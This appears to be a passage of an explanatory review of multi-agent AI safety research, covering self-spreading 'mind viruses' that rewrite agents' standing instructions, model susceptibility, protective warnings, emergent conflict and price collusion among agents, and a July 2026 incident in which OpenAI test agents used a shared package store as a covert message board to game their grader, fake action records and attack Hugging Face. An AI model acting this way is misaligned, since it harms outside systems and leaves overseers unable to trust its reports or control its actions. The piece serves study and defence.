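| Where the carrier kept the text | Share of attempts (%) | New agent converted (%) | Failed because of the carrier (%) | Failed because of the new agent (%) |
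|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 88 | 55 | 23 | 22 |
| Other files | 12 | 17 | 68 | 14 |

Weighted by their share of attempts, the two rows give a p of about 0.50, so an action virus would spread if each carrier met more than two new agents. If every carrier kept the text in other files, each would need to meet about six. These carriers often didn't mention the idea. An agent that can rewrite its own standing instructions is therefore much easier to recruit as a carrier. The agents in the test could do this because the researchers modelled their software on OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents.

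In a real network, an agent would often meet others that already carry the idea, and the estimate of two meetings does not account for this. The estimate also comes from texts that were selected because they succeeded and were tested on models that accepted them.

Some messages also lost their original, harmful point as they spread, because agents reworded the broader ideas over several steps. A message about American dominance became one about the kind of computers the agents ran on, and a call for AI rights became a general pledge to treat other agents as real. The reworded messages spread just as well, so counting the agents carrying them would alone have overstated how far the original ideology had spread. The content survived best when agents copied it word for word.

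### Which models resisted, and what a warning achieved

The researchers conclude that the most advanced models tend to be less susceptible, with exceptions. The table compares five models.

| Model | AI-rule idea, software team | Action viruses, chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | spread | spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | did not spread | spread |
| GPT-5.4 | did not spread | spread about as well as with Haiku 4.5 |
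| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | did not spread | did not spread |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | very resistant |

GPT-5.4 resisted the openly harmful idea but not the action viruses, which presented a harmful act as useful. Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on an action virus even when the virus was in its own standing instructions, and it warned the other agent. General ability therefore did not reliably predict resistance, much as the personality test did not reliably predict danger in *PsySafe*'s comparison of models. The harmless and harmful ideas in the chain experiment are hard to compare directly because the researchers developed the harmless ones on Haiku 4.5 and the harmful ones on Gemini 3 Flash.

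Agents with nothing to do and no defined character were the easiest to convert. Agents with programming work passed the idea on less often, mainly because the work distracted them. This suggests another bias in the platform simulations, whose agents had no job beyond using the platform and so may have been easier to influence than agents with work to finish.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions gave almost complete protection, even when the researchers searched for versions of these ideas that could get past the warning. Warned agents sometimes also persuaded an agent carrying such an idea to remove the text from its files.

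A general warning did much less against the invented claims in the Hong Kong study. This is probably because a mind virus contains a request to change the agent's own instructions and recruit others, which the agent can recognize without knowing any facts about the subject. False claims about an invented product include no such request. The search that failed to beat the warning was also fairly simple, so a more determined attacker might do better.

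The researchers then searched for ideas that could spread through posts on a copy of a social network for agents, but the search failed. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, other posts competed for attention, and reposts weakened the message until it died out. Papadopoulos and colleagues got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only when ordinary malware did part of the copying.

They also examined Moltbook, a real social network for agents that had tens of thousands of active agents at its peak. They found several attempts to spread ideas in this way but no evidence of a very successful one. This is evidence against rapid spread through public posts alone, although real platforms may change as agents become more capable and stay online longer.

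### Harm without malicious instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) covers cases in which nobody told the agents to do harm. All the agents ran on Claude models.

In one test, three copies of the same model had to translate one program into three programming languages. They had no information about one another at first. They soon treated one another's interference as deliberate and began to lock one another's accounts, shut down one another's programs and disguise their own code as someone else's. The test included 120 runs of up to four hours for each model. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

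Mythos agents often locked the others out before making peace, so more capable models were not simply more peaceful. Experiments that start with a malicious agent can't detect this kind of harm, because each agent was following an ordinary order and the orders themselves caused the conflict.

Collusion also appeared without malicious instructions. Three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each instructed to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used a public list to match prices to the penny. Both results fit Ren and colleagues' definition of collusion if the system's designer meant the sellers to compete.

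Other tests showed how similarly agents on the same model can behave. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. In a contest for limited computing time, agents sent 2.4 million job requests in one run, and the system accepted 117. A shared model can therefore produce the same behavior in many agents at once, even if they don't communicate. Studies of spread need a control group of agents that can't communicate, or researchers may mistake this similarity for contagion.

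Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. It still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation.

Anthropic also tested how agents handle a dishonest source. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scripted sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. At higher rates of lying, accuracy fell to about 62 percent for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85 percent for Mythos 5. Newer models generally did better, so the chatroom study, which used Vicuna and models of its generation, probably overstates how easily the best current agents believe one liar.

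However, more suspicion isn't always better, because an agent that always sides with the majority would resist a lone attacker but also ignore a lone honest member that knows the answer. In another test, four agents each knew different facts. The facts they all shared favored the wrong choice, and only one agent knew each fact that pointed to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85 percent of 400 runs, while groups running on the other models did so in 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

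The study gives mixed evidence on how much coordination adds to a group's abilities. A team of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in open-source software using 27 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), or about 10 flaws per million tokens. Agents searching separately found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. But roughly half of the flaws the team found were in parts of the software that the separate agents weren't told to search. Without those, the team found about 5 per million, which Anthropic calls comparable to the separate agents' rate.

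Teams did worse when the parts of a job depended on one another. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a game and measured the share of their proposed code changes that ended up in it. That share fell as teams grew, steeply for the older models. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had more changes accepted, but mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined shared work with a high rate of accepted changes. A malicious group would face the same difficulty in a plan with many connected parts. A social-media campaign has far fewer connected parts, since each account can post and repost without waiting for the others.

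### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the records for their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research organization.

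OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular known weakness in a program. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Some found that they could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages.

Between July 8 and 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this message board. Their main goal was to fool the program they expected to score their work. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about that program. But according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI did not check how the agents had reached their answers, so many agents could have passed with answers they already had.

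The agents' reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the others on the board, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. No attacker had altered the agents, and no agent had instructions to harm Hugging Face, which sets this case apart from almost every experiment described earlier.

### How far the attack resembles the spread in the experiments

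Agents influenced one another through the board. After one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of active agents taking part in the attack quickly climbed from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. The board had 533 active agents in that period.

The records also show individual ideas spreading between agents. On July 9, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a similar agent apparently had the same idea independently, and its mailbox caught on. Another agent later looked into someone else's mailbox, noted the new convention in its reasoning and copied it. A method for faking the record of an agent's actions also spread after some agents posted it, and it appears in about 7 percent of the transcripts, mostly as small tests.

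Persuasion also played a part. Some agents agreed to experiments that would ruin their own chance of passing but give the others useful information. When one tried to put off its experiment for two hours, another argued that the first agent's score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds. The first agent apparently went ahead.

Leaders emerged without anyone appointing them, as in the fraud simulation. While active, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to it. The incident can't show whether leaders made the group more harmful, because there is no similar group without leaders to compare it with.

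Much of the agents' shared behavior, however, had a common cause. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on one unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of them also faced the same kind of impossible task. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The longer an agent had to work on its task, the more likely it was to take part.

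The agents also had a shared history of leaving notes for one another during training, which OpenAI's agents had done since May. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised communication channels. The attack therefore resembles experiments that altered a whole team at least as much as those that altered one member.

Agents usually found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so they were a selected group out of tens of thousands. The 58 percent share (700 out of 1,200) therefore isn't the rate at which ordinary agents would join an attack. The figure of over 90 percent applies to an even narrower group, those still active when the attack took off.

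Nobody has reported a comparison with similar agents that had no message board, the kind of test that Yang and colleagues propose. Agents were trying to cheat before they found the board, so the messages can't explain their willingness to cheat. But the messages help explain why hundreds of agents attacked the same company and how they got so far. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached goals that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. OpenAI lists messages between agents as one of three causes, along with the impossible tasks and the models' persistence.

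The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They found that Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

### Safeguards in use and the limits of testing single agents

The attack took place in a test for which OpenAI had removed the safeguards it gives its customers, so that the test would show the models' full abilities. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the company found that its production software and system prompt could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

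Like the warning in *Mind Viruses*, this suggests that standing instructions strongly affect what an agent does, and that experiments without them overstate the risk from agents in products. But OpenAI was testing its own safeguards. It also measured how a model tends to behave, not how a group does, so we can't tell from this result whether the prompt would still work when hundreds of other agents are urging an attack. And companies test unreleased models without these safeguards, as OpenAI did here, so some agents that can do damage run without this protection.

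Testing agents one at a time can miss other dangers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members and may have dangerous abilities that none of them has alone. Its example is the GTG-1002 incident, in which Anthropic's monitoring failed because someone had deliberately split harmful tasks among several agents. Hagag and colleagues found the same weakness in their star-shaped teams, so that result does carry over to real use. The July attack supports the principle less directly, because many of its agents were misbehaving before they found one another.
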